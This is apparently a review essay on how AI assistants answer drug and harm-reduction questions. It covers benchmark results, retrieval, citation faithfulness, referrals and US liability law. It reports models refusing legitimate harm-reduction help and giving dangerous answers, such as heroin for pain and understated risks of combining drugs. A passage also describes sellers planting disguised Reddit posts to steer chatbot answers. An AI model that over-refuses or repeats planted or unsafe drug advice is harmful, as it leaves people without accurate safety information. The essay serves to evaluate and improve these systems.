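| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 86.3% | 93.3% | 86% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.4% | 91.0% | 88% | 91% |
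| o4-mini | 88.8% | 91.0% | 89% | 91% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 86.9% | 88.2% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 81.7% | 87.4% | 79% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.4% | 83.1% | 83% | 70% |
| OpenBio-70B (medical) | 59.0% | 55.1% | 59% | 55% |

No model reached 90% accuracy without retrieval. Retrieval raised the accuracy of nine of the 11, and the best reached about 95%. Wang and colleagues name o3-mini as the best in their text, but DeepSeek-R1-70B scored slightly higher in their results. OpenBio-70B came last because it answered "no" to almost every question. A 70-billion-parameter OpenBio model also came closest to the doctor's advice in Chandra and colleagues' study, so a good score on one test may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

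Retrieval mainly corrected wrong "no" answers, based on rates calculated from the paper's other figures rather than its averages. Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "yes" to about 1.4% of the questions and "no" to about 10.6%. Retrieval cut the wrong "no" answers to about 5.6% and left the wrong "yes" answers at 1.4%. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, retrieval cut wrong "no" answers from about 10.8% to 3.4% and barely changed wrong "yes" answers.

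In most of these questions, "yes" means something is safe. Retrieval therefore made the models less overcautious but did little to reduce false reassurance, which is the more dangerous mistake. This interpretation doesn't fit every question, because some ask about contraindications or necessary precautions, where "no" may be the dangerous answer. Reducing overcaution is still useful, since people who are told "no" about everything may start ignoring the advice.

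### When retrieval stopped models answering

Qwen-3-32B answered 96% of all the questions on its own but only 59% with retrieval. On the yes/no questions, its accuracy appeared to improve, but the share it answered correctly fell from 79% to 43%. Worse, by the same kind of calculation, with retrieval it answered about two-thirds of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" but only about a third of those whose correct answer was "no". Gemma-3-27B also left questions unanswered, but mostly those whose correct answer was "yes".

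Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training stopped some models from answering and that the extra text distracted others from their instructions. Some failures were mechanical. With retrieval, OpenBio-70B gave no usable answer to any of the 150 combination questions, producing only a placeholder where a source should have been. GPT-4.1's response rate on those questions fell from 100% to 93.3%, partly because models sometimes reworded the risk grade. A person could have understood a reworded grade, so some missing answers would not have mattered in a real conversation.

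### Numbers and combinations

The models did much worse on questions with numerical answers. Accuracy was often below 60%, even though Wang and colleagues accepted answers up to 50% too high or too low. Retrieval helped, but not enough to make the answers dependable.

Their main example of a dangerous answer also shows how hard such questions are to mark. Asked how much ketamine produces a strong effect, o3-mini gave an amount a third higher than the figure in the answer key. But the key said "more than" that figure, so o3-mini's answer arguably agreed with it. Many harm reduction workers would consider it better to decline to give an amount, but doing so would have lowered the model's response rate. An error in how long withdrawal usually lasts also counts the same as an equal error in a dose, though the dose error is much more likely to hurt someone.

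The models mostly overestimated the danger of drug combinations. But they sometimes rated a pair at least two levels safer than TripSit does, which Wang and colleagues define as a severe underestimate. For example, o4-mini described opioids with ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision. TripSit rates the pair "Dangerous" because someone who passes out may choke on vomit. The mention of supervision makes the answer more reasonable, but someone taking the drugs at home would not have it.

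Retrieval eliminated these severe underestimates, but more answers rated the risk one level too low. Wang and colleagues give the example of describing a "Dangerous" drug pair as one to use with caution. TripSit defines "Caution" pairs as not usually physically harmful, so even a one-level error could lead to the death of someone about to add a second sedative.

### Where the answer key came from

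HRIPBench's answer key came from the same four sources as the library that supplied passages to the models (Drug Science, Talk to Frank, Drugs and Me, and TripSit), which is a more basic weakness than its scoring. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, wrote the yes/no and numerical questions and answers from those sources. A script took the answers about drug combinations directly from TripSit's chart, which no outsider appears to have audited.

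The test therefore measures how well a model agrees with the four sources, which may be wrong. Suppose they are wrong on 5% of the yes/no questions. An assistant that copied them perfectly would score 100%, while one that gave the true answer every time would score 95%. The scores with retrieval are in this range, so if one model scores a few points higher than another, it could be more accurate or it could be repeating the sources' mistakes more often.

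The shared key also makes retrieval look more helpful than it would be for real users. Every question in HRIPBench came from the library, so the library always contains the answer. Real users also ask about drugs the library doesn't cover, and retrieval helps much less with those questions.

*Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (2026) has a milder version of the problem. Its system retrieves from the US Drug Enforcement Administration and PubMed. Five experts wrote questions on subjects that those sources cover, and two of the five then rated the answers. Human experts can notice when a source is wrong, but the test still had no questions on subjects missing from the sources.

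HRIPBench is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether an assistant follows a library its developer has already chosen, since agreement with the sources is the right measure of that. Its failures are more informative than its successes. The combination chart was in the library, so a model that received the right entry and copied it would have made no mistakes on those questions. Even if the answer key is flawed, the remaining errors must have occurred because the search missed the entry or the model misread or ignored it.

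### Benefits and dangers in drug information

An assistant that answers from memory depends on what its training text contained. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) checked whether general writing about medicines covers their dangers as well as their benefits. For each of 574 drugs, they took three conditions the drug treats and three contraindications, which are conditions that make it unsafe. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. They then searched for each condition in the drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 research abstracts.

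These texts listed 29.0% of the benefits and 15.9% of the contraindications. The odds of a benefit appearing were about 2.2 times the odds of a contraindication appearing (0.41 versus 0.19). The ratio was almost the same when Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug only with itself, so the gap isn't due to famous drugs having longer articles. Official US drug labels, which were available for 472 of the drugs, showed no such gap, listing 23.7% of the benefits and 22.9% of the contraindications.

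The models had a similar imbalance. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on benefits rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. The researchers can't show that the training text caused this, because they didn't have access to it. The models are also small and date from 2024, and today's leading assistants can probably identify far more contraindications.

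When a retrieved passage stated a contraindication, models used it as well as they used a stated benefit. On the 135 contraindication questions where the drug label named the condition, replacing general text with the label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Some of that fall may be harmless, since the models could choose "not enough information" and tended to do so when a passage didn't contain the answer. Across all 346 questions, switching to the label raised accuracy only from about 26% to 29%.

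A developer who uses drug labels should include the full text of each label. The "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of the contraindications in the study's answer key, compared with 22.9% for the whole label. Most of the contraindications found in the labels were in the warnings and the advice for particular groups of patients. Labels may have had an advantage in this study because the answer key came from a database that draws on regulatory records.

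The study didn't cover drug interactions or illicit drugs, which have no label. It also didn't include harm reduction sites. Those sites are organised around risk, so they may well have a different balance. If so, they would be a useful addition to a library of general medical text.

### Tests of newer models

The models in HRIPBench date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. Research lags behind new releases. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues) was published in September 2026 but used GPT-4, the latest version when the students took their survey in autumn 2023.

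*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also reports answers from July 2025, but its marking scheme suits the subject better. The 60-point scheme is based on the published guidance of harm reduction services. Four assistants were asked 12 questions about filters that make injecting safer and where to get help in the Australian state of Victoria. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 refused to explain how to use a filter, and DeepSeek R1 wrongly discouraged using filters at all. ChatGPT-4o recommended a syringe too small for many tablets.

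That version of DeepSeek R1 appears to be the model that did best on HRIPBench's yes/no questions with retrieval. HRIPBench gave models the role of answering harm reduction questions and required a yes or no, while Choo and colleagues typed their questions into public chat services with no instructions. A developer's instructions may matter as much as the model. But Choo and colleagues' study is small, and the two people who marked the answers knew which assistant had written each one.

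*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios from clinical guidelines, nine of them about harm reduction, and scored wrong statements separately from harmful omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.16 out of 3 for wrong statements and 0.79 out of 4 for omissions. On average, all six models left out something important, but most seldom said anything dangerous. Gringras chose scenarios in which caution conflicts with good care, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer omissions.

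In one scenario, someone who has taken Xanax every day for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude refused all five times to write this person a tapering schedule, but provided one every time a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Gringras treats the difference as withheld help, although Claude also warned the patient against stopping suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. No guideline supports the particular ten-day schedule in the answer key, and the suit over the woman with epilepsy alleges that ChatGPT caused a death by writing a taper. It is therefore questionable to require an assistant to provide a schedule here.

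The omission scores also depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Claude Opus 4.6 marked every model's answers, including its own. A second marker, Gemini 3 Flash, used a different marking scheme and found no omission in 86.6% of the answers where Claude had found one. Under its own marking, Claude left out more for patients than for doctors by 0.65 points, compared with 0.06 points under Gemini's. Two physicians who used Gemini's scheme agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Claude's stricter scores aren't obviously the right ones.

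Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested even newer models but measured nearly the opposite of what HRIPBench measures. They wrote 1,100 high-risk medical queries that call for refusal, caution or redirection, and counted unsafe replies. GPT-5.3 replied unsafely 0.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.8% and Grok-4.3 8.7%. Drug interactions were the weakest area for every model except Grok.

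A model that refused every drug question would do badly on HRIPBench, but it would avoid unsafe replies in this test. A reply that firmly tells someone not to add the second sedative and lists the warning signs of failing breathing should do well on both. Li and colleagues also found that extra medical training can make a model less safe. One version of Llama gave unsafe content in 1.6% of replies, compared with 61.2% for a version that another team had trained further on medical material.

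### Interactions between prescribed medicines

Clinical databases offer an independent way to check a model's answers. In September 2025, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only (*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, 2026). It reported 726 interactions. The clinical database UpToDate rated 80 of these as serious and 297 as minor, and did not list the other 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as serious.

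So many warnings would be hard for a doctor to use, and a patient might stop a necessary medicine because of one. But some of the 349 may have been real, since clinical databases often disagree about which drugs interact. The headline accuracy of 65.5% is less useful than it looks, because it measures how often ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on which of two serious grades to assign, in patients who had a serious interaction. Ceylan and colleagues also report that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction and that the median patient had none, which can't both be true.

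Two assistants can have similar accuracy but make very different mistakes. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked ChatGPT and Gemini against a guideline on how long to stop blood thinners before certain anaesthetic procedures. ChatGPT's answers matched the guideline in 64% of cases and Gemini's in 62%. But ChatGPT recommended too short a wait in 20% of cases and never too long a wait, while Gemini recommended too short a wait in 12% and too long a wait in 22%. Too short a wait can cause serious bleeding, so Gemini was probably safer despite its slightly lower score.

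### Comparing assistants with the alternatives

No published study appears to have compared how an assistant, a curated site and a forum answer the same drug questions, with all the answers marked against an independent key. Only such a comparison could test the claim that people end up with worse information when an assistant refuses to answer, which is part of the case for assistants answering in their own words. Choo and colleagues say that comparisons with search engines and human advice could still be investigated.

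Few studies compare assistants with people, and most are old. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each answer preferred the answers from the centre's physicians and found fewer factual errors in them than in ChatGPT 3.5's. This is good evidence, but about an outdated model that people should no longer use. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) is newer but didn't compare the model's answers with clinicians'. The psychiatric model it tested generally couldn't answer questions about drug interactions and left them to clinicians.

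A fair comparison would use questions people have actually asked, with the slang and missing details left in. The kind of panel needed to audit TripSit's chart could write the answer key before seeing any answers. Without knowing the source of each answer, it would then grade a current assistant with and without retrieval, the relevant page of a curated site, and the replies a forum had given within the first hour. Wang and colleagues' questions would be unsuitable because TripSit's own chart is their answer key, so TripSit would score 100%.

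The assistant would also need a chance to ask the user questions. HRIPBench and most of the other tests allowed only one reply per question. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) more realistically simulated a week of conversation between a fictional drinker and each of seven chatbots. A similar test for the sedative question could show whether an assistant asks what else the person has taken and notices when their replies become confused.

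Even a very accurate assistant may not improve people's decisions. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which language models correctly identified 94.9% of medical conditions on their own, but people who used the same models did no better than a control group without them.

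## What goes wrong when an assistant cites, retrieves or hands over

An assistant's answer can go wrong even when the outside source it uses is right. Most of the evidence comes from general health questions or from tests about suicide, because few researchers have looked at drug questions separately.

### Links that don't support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a link: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Suppose an assistant calls two sedatives a low-risk pair and links to a real page about only one of them. The page exists but doesn't support the claim. Even a good page about the pair may apply only to people who take prescribed doses and haven't been drinking.

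Some references that assistants give don't exist. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 orthopaedic recommendations and collected 2,736 references. About 7% were invented, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error was in the PubMed number, and a wrong number can take a reader to a different paper.

An audit described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* tested five chatbots in February 2025, and none produced a fully accurate reference list. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the chatbots might have done better on everyday questions. But they sounded confident throughout and refused only two of 250 questions, one of them about anabolic steroids.

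A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot than an invented citation, because the link works and the page looks respectable. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

The largest recent check on health questions covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got a summary for 96.4% of them. They used software to compare each cited statement with the pages cited for it. After correcting for the software being stricter than human readers, they estimated that the pages supported about 57% of the statements they could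 check (plausible range 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

Agnoli and colleagues also scored the summaries against criteria written by doctors. Summaries that followed their sources closely were no more accurate or complete than those that didn't, and summaries with no sources scored about as well as those with them. This may be because Google's model writes much of the answer from memory and finds links afterwards, but the researchers couldn't test this. They did find a very weak relationship when they looked only at short questions. Still, the presence of links beside an answer is almost no evidence that it is right.

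The summaries also left out sources more often when a mistake could do more harm. About 18% of those on high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies, cited nothing, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. The gap was smaller for short questions, so someone who types "can I take these together" is probably more likely to get a link than someone who describes their evening in detail.

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues tested ten web-searching assistants on 11,200 Stack Exchange questions about subjects from medicine to programming. They judged that 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source. No assistant did well on both measures. GPT-5 usually chose suitable sources but misrepresented them 42.3% of the time. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources only 12.3% of the time, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable.

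A page is rated "unsuitable" based on who published it, so a personal blog cited for a medical question fails regardless of its content. A correct warning on Bluelight would probably fail too, while a government page that never mentions the drug combination in question could pass. The misrepresentation score is therefore more useful for drug questions, though it may be too low for forums, which often block the software that Seo and colleagues used to collect pages.

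Assistants don't seem to rely mainly on disreputable sites. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined ChatGPT's answers to 100 common health questions and found that over 75% of its sources were established institutions, a category that included Wikipedia. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD more than ordinary search results did, but the differences in quality were small. Assistants are weaker at matching a particular sentence to a cited page that supports it.

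A link can also make people trust a guess. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they already had doubts.

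Few people check the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source inside an AI summary about 1% of the time.

The most promising remedy is to show readers the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software can check whether each quotation appears in the source, so invented ones can be blocked before they reach readers.

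Most of the models could copy text accurately but often quoted too little of it. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For the best models, full support was between 72% and 78%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so in most of the cases that had fallen short, the evidence was there but the model had quoted too short a passage. A developer could add that second search and withhold any reassuring claim that still lacks a supporting quotation.

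For the sedative question, this would mean quoting TripSit on the pair next to the answer. A drowsy reader could compare two sentences more easily than open a new page, but would still be relying on TripSit to be right.

### Posts that become advice

In 2025, someone reading r/FamilyMedicine in Reddit's app noticed an AI-written suggestion titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". It came from Reddit Answers, a chatbot that answers from Reddit posts. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that one of the approaches was kratom, despite its opioid-like effects.

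A moderator who asked Reddit Answers more questions got worse answers. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the tool suggested that people with chronic pain stop their prescribed medicines and take large amounts of kratom, and that heroin could relieve pain. Its advice on fever in newborns mixed sound steps with dangerous ones.

The heroin suggestion came from one person's comment, which Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin* quotes: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." The writer was describing their own life, and "ironically" suggests they knew how odd it sounded. Under a question about pain relief, the comment became a recommendation. Erowid's editors change "you" to "me" to prevent this kind of misreading. The software mistakenly treated the comment as an answer, and a quotation beside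 the claim wouldn't have helped, because the comment was real and did recommend heroin, in a way.

Moderators of health subreddits complained that they couldn't switch the feature off or report a bad answer. Reddit then stopped showing these related answers beside posts on sensitive topics. That made people less likely to come across one by accident, but Reddit didn't mention in its statement any change to what the chatbot would write when asked directly.

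Reddit also said that the chatbot leaves out private, quarantined and "not safe for work" communities. This keeps out some reckless posts, though evidently not the heroin comment. But if a drug subreddit carries one of those labels, the chatbot also loses its moderators' warnings and has to draw its answers to drug questions from communities that know less about drugs.

Google tried something similar with "What People Suggest", which used AI to sort online health discussions into themes, with links to the originals. *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up*, Google's March 2025 announcement, gives the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. That is a sensible use of forum posts because people with arthritis can tell whether an exercise hurts, but they couldn't judge the safety of an unfamiliar drug combination in the same way.

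The feature lasted about a year at most. Google had confirmed its removal by March 2026, and eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) linked the removal to criticism that the material came from forum conversations instead of medical professionals. Schoon's *Google scraps 'What people suggest' feature that pulled health tips from Reddit* reports Google's response that it had dropped the feature months earlier to simplify its results page, and that the decision "had nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature". A Google post from November 2025 did announce the end of some little-used features, but did not name this one.

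The removal of What People Suggest is therefore poor evidence that summarising forums is dangerous. Schoon mentions misleading health advice from AI Overviews, a separate product, but no harmful answer from What People Suggest. The failures of Reddit Answers are better documented, but a moderator who was looking for problems found the worst replies, and nobody has reported how often ordinary users saw similar ones.

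Old pages, such as those on counterfeit pills that predate nitazenes, cause less obvious errors. Software can filter them out only if it can determine their age, and Agnoli and colleagues found that pages cited in Google's summaries were slightly less likely than ordinary search results to show when they were written and updated.

An assistant can also drop the caveat from a passage it cites, so that "low risk at a regular dose, with nothing else taken" becomes "low risk". Seo and colleagues' scoring scheme had intermediate grades for distortions like this, but most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. Dropped caveats may therefore be less common than wholly unsupported claims. They could still do more damage in drug advice, because the caveat is often what keeps someone alive, and a reader who opens the link will find a page that seems to agree with the answer.

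### Text that sellers plant

Some false text on community forums is deliberate. The moderators of r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, say companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have been posting there in disguise so that chatbots will pick up the posts. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators responded by banning new posts on both subjects.

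Peptide sellers use Reddit to influence AI answers, a practice marketers call AI-engine optimisation. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*, they choose Reddit because ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cite it so often, and they target busy threads, which AI systems tend to give more weight. Sellers have long posted fake reviews on drug forums, but a forum regular may recognise a new account that praises one brand. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary doesn't see the account or its history.

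The moderators can see the posts but not their effect on chatbots, so it isn't clear whether the campaign has changed many answers. Peptides are a good target, though. Drugbot's team named them among the drugs with very little credible information, and a few planted posts can make up a large share of what a search finds on a subject like that. The same number of posts about a well-studied drug like diazepam would compete with thousands of better pages.

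The ban stops the advertising, but the community also loses warnings about bad batches.

Keeping raw posts out of the library, as Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano propose, would have prevented the heroin answer and most planted advertising, but it would also lose early warnings. A developer who wants to keep those could let a single unreviewed post add a warning, dated and worded as one person's account. No number of unreviewed posts would be enough for a reassurance or a recommendation. A seller could still plant a false warning about a competitor's product, but that would do much less harm than a false reassurance.

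### Referrals that lead nowhere

An assistant that hands someone over to a helpline or peer service depends on that person to make contact, and no published study appears to have measured how many do. The 1% click rate for sources in Google's summaries is a poor guide, because most of those users had no emergency and already had an answer. A frightened person has more reason to follow a link but may also be drowsy, ashamed or worried about the police, so the rate could be higher than 1% and still be low.

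Assistants now refer people to help more often than they used to. KJZZ (2023) reported that ChatGPT left out crisis services in almost 80% of its answers to questions on subjects such as addiction, violence and mental health. *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* (Science News) describes a later study in which general chatbots failed to suggest a suitable service in about 25% of conversations with simulated teenagers in crisis. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries directed people to care with suitable urgency on 94.9% of 413 emergency questions. These tests used different products and questions, so the improvement may be smaller than the figures suggest.

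A referral doesn't make up for harmful advice elsewhere in the reply. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes research in which models had become better at spotting suicide risk but often gave people harmful material in the same response that told them to seek support. Accounts of Sam Nelson's last chat describe much the same pattern, in which the assistant gave a warning and then a dose.

An assistant may give the user the wrong number to call. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent increasingly alarming messages about suicide to 29 chatbots, 24 of them designed for mental health and five for general use. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country, usually the United States. Even after the researchers stated their location, only just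 over half of the apps could provide the right number, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The results are weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini because most of the products tested were specialist apps.

Bigger companies have made similar mistakes. In tests by the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American suicide hotline number instead of the current number, 988 (PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). Futurism posed as a suicidal customer to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which frequently gave wrong hotline numbers.

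A correct phone number can come too late or be awkward to use. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a number to call. Two of the three gave it only in their tenth message, after missing an earlier chance, and the user couldn't tap either number to call it. Typing a number by hand, a small nuisance for most people, is an obstacle for someone who has taken a sedative.

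None of these tests covered poison centres, but their phone numbers also differ between countries, so assistants may well make the same mistakes with them. This is one of the easier failures to fix, because a language model doesn't need to remember phone numbers. The developer can keep a list of services by country, have someone ring each number on a schedule, and use ordinary software to show the right one as a button. If the assistant doesn't know where the person is, it should ask, and tell them to use their local emergency number in the meantime.

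A handover also fails if nobody answers. Before sending someone to a forum or volunteer chat, software could check whether a volunteer is online or how long recent posts have waited for a reply, and offer a staffed service if the wait is long.

Mental health services have begun to try a closer handover. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, set up a procedure in which people help screen users of a mental health chatbot for suicide risk and pass them on to clinicians, so the person in danger doesn't have to make the first call. The procedure needs trained staff on duty and some way to reach the user, which a general assistant with anonymous users lacks.

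An assistant may limit what it tells a 15-year-old about drugs and then link to a site written for adults that includes doses and reports of enjoyable experiences. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens. A developer could send users it believes to be under 18 to a youth drug service or a poison centre instead of general drug sites. But age estimates are often wrong, and a teenager who has already taken something needs the same urgent warning as an adult, so the developer should restrict only the links, not the safety advice.

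### What happens to the communities

An assistant that answers from a website's text gives people less reason to visit the site. In the Pew data, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches that didn't. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries, many of which have short answers. A newer analysis by the research firm SparkToro found that 68% of Google searches from January to April 2026 ended without a click, and that click-through rates fell by nearly 60% when a summary appeared (Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*).

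*Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, thinks people want both AI and the web, and that AI can easily replace some websites but not others. On that view, a chart of drug combinations would be easier to replace than a forum, because a summary can reproduce a risk grade but can't replace people who keep someone company through a bad night.

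No one appears to have published figures for drug sites, so the effect on Bluelight or Erowid is a guess. Forum moderators already restrict simple questions and might be glad if assistants answered them, but regular contributors usually start out as readers, so losing readers could mean losing future contributors. If about 1 reader in 100 becomes a regular contributor, a forum that gains 10,000 new readers a year gains 100 contributors. If a 60% fall in visits from search reduced new readers by the same share, it would gain 40. The loss would be hard to notice at first because existing members would still be posting. Later, fewer people would be around to answer questions or report a new pill, and assistants would eventually have less to draw on too.

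*What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) describes a control that Google was introducing in August 2026 to let sites opt out of its AI search features. Opting out might keep some visitors for a harm reduction site, but Google's summary would still appear and would have to rely on other sources, perhaps worse ones. Because the site exists to keep people alive, the people who run it may accept fewer visits to avoid a worse summary. It would be better for them if the summary gave a short, accurate warning and a prominent link to the site for details.

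People also post AI text back into the communities. The r/biohackers moderators complained of "AI usage flooding the sub." Someone might ask a chatbot about a drug and paste the answer into a thread, and a later search could return it as if it were a member's own knowledge. If 20 people post the same mistaken answer, a reader sees 20 posts that agree. An investigator looking for signals could also mistake the posts for independent reports, even though nobody had taken the drug.

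No one knows how common this loop is on drug forums. Moderators could ask members to label pasted AI answers so that researchers could leave those posts out of their counts, but many people won't label them. The best protection is to give more weight to posts with details that a chatbot wouldn't have, such as a drug-checking result, and to accounts that were active before chatbots became popular. Both rules would also give less weight to some honest newcomers.

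### One question, four ways to answer it

Suppose someone swallowed one sedative half an hour ago and asks whether they can add another. The table shows what happens under each course if the assistant makes the most likely mistake and nobody has checked the reply in advance.

| What the assistant does | Likely failure | Who could catch it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | It reassures the person, or reasons correctly about the drug they named and misses the alcohol they didn't mention | A friend who reads the reply; later, a reviewer who samples conversations | Minutes if a friend is there; otherwise weeks, or never |
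| Citing | It puts a genuine link beside a claim that the page doesn't support | The person, if they open the page and read it; an outside auditor | Minutes, but very few people click; an audit takes months |
| Retrieval | It fetches a page about only one of the drugs, or a post by someone who took both and slept well | Software that rejects passages not naming both drugs; the library's editor | Before the reply appears, if the software works; an editor needs days |
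| Handing over | It gives another country's number, or the person decides not to ring | The person, when the call fails; an operator, if they get through | Seconds for a dead number; nobody may notice a call that never happens |

The person asking is a poor safeguard in every row, and becomes a worse one as the sedative takes effect. Reviewers, editors and auditors will nearly always act too late to help that person, though they can protect people who ask later. A friend could step in quickly, but many people who ask are alone.

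One advantage of retrieval is that software can check a passage before anyone reads the answer. Developers could add some of this protection to citing and handing over by using the same software to check quotations and phone numbers. When the model answers from memory, the software has no source to compare the answer against. The nearest equivalent is a fixed rule that blocks any reply calling two sedatives safe together, whatever else the reply says.

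## Who is responsible for the advice and what is owed to contributors

Several parties may have contributed to an assistant's wrong answer about adding a second sedative, including the forum member who posted the bad advice, the site that hosted it and the developer whose assistant repeated it. American law treats them differently, and the developer's liability may depend on whether the assistant links to the post, copies it or rewrites it. No court appears to have decided a case about harm from an assistant's drug advice, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over advertisements, defamation and suicide.

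### Hosting a post and rewriting it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users write. Its key sentence, quoted in the magazine Reason, bars courts from treating a site as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a Bluelight member wrote that two sedatives were safe together and a reader died after acting on that advice, the reader's family would have great difficulty suing Bluelight. They could sue the member if they could find out who it was. The law gives much less protection to Erowid's staff-written pages and TripSit's chart, because the sites produce those themselves.

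An assistant that rewrites the Bluelight post may also lose Section 230 protection. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two rulings about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook that a federal judge in California made on the same day in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread text written by the scammers, and the judge dismissed the case. On one reading, Section 230 covers text that a model copies word for word but not new text that it writes. A company without Section 230 protection can still win on other grounds. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* too, because federal securities law barred the claims.

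If that reading is right, a developer faces less legal risk when the assistant copies TripSit's entry than when it explains the entry to a frightened person. That is an odd incentive, because copying can also do harm. Reddit's software presented the member's comment about heroin as an approach to pain relief. If an injured reader sued, Reddit could argue that the member wrote the comment, but the reader could argue that Reddit was responsible for how it was presented.

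Courts have yet to decide how to treat AI summaries of users' content, and they may count a summary of user reviews as new content, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). Choosing which posts to show is also legally disputed. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court let claims over a recommendation algorithm proceed, with *Patterson v. Meta*, in which a New York court held that Section 230 protects such algorithms. Retrieval involves a similar choice, so a developer can't be sure that quoting posts exactly is legally safe.

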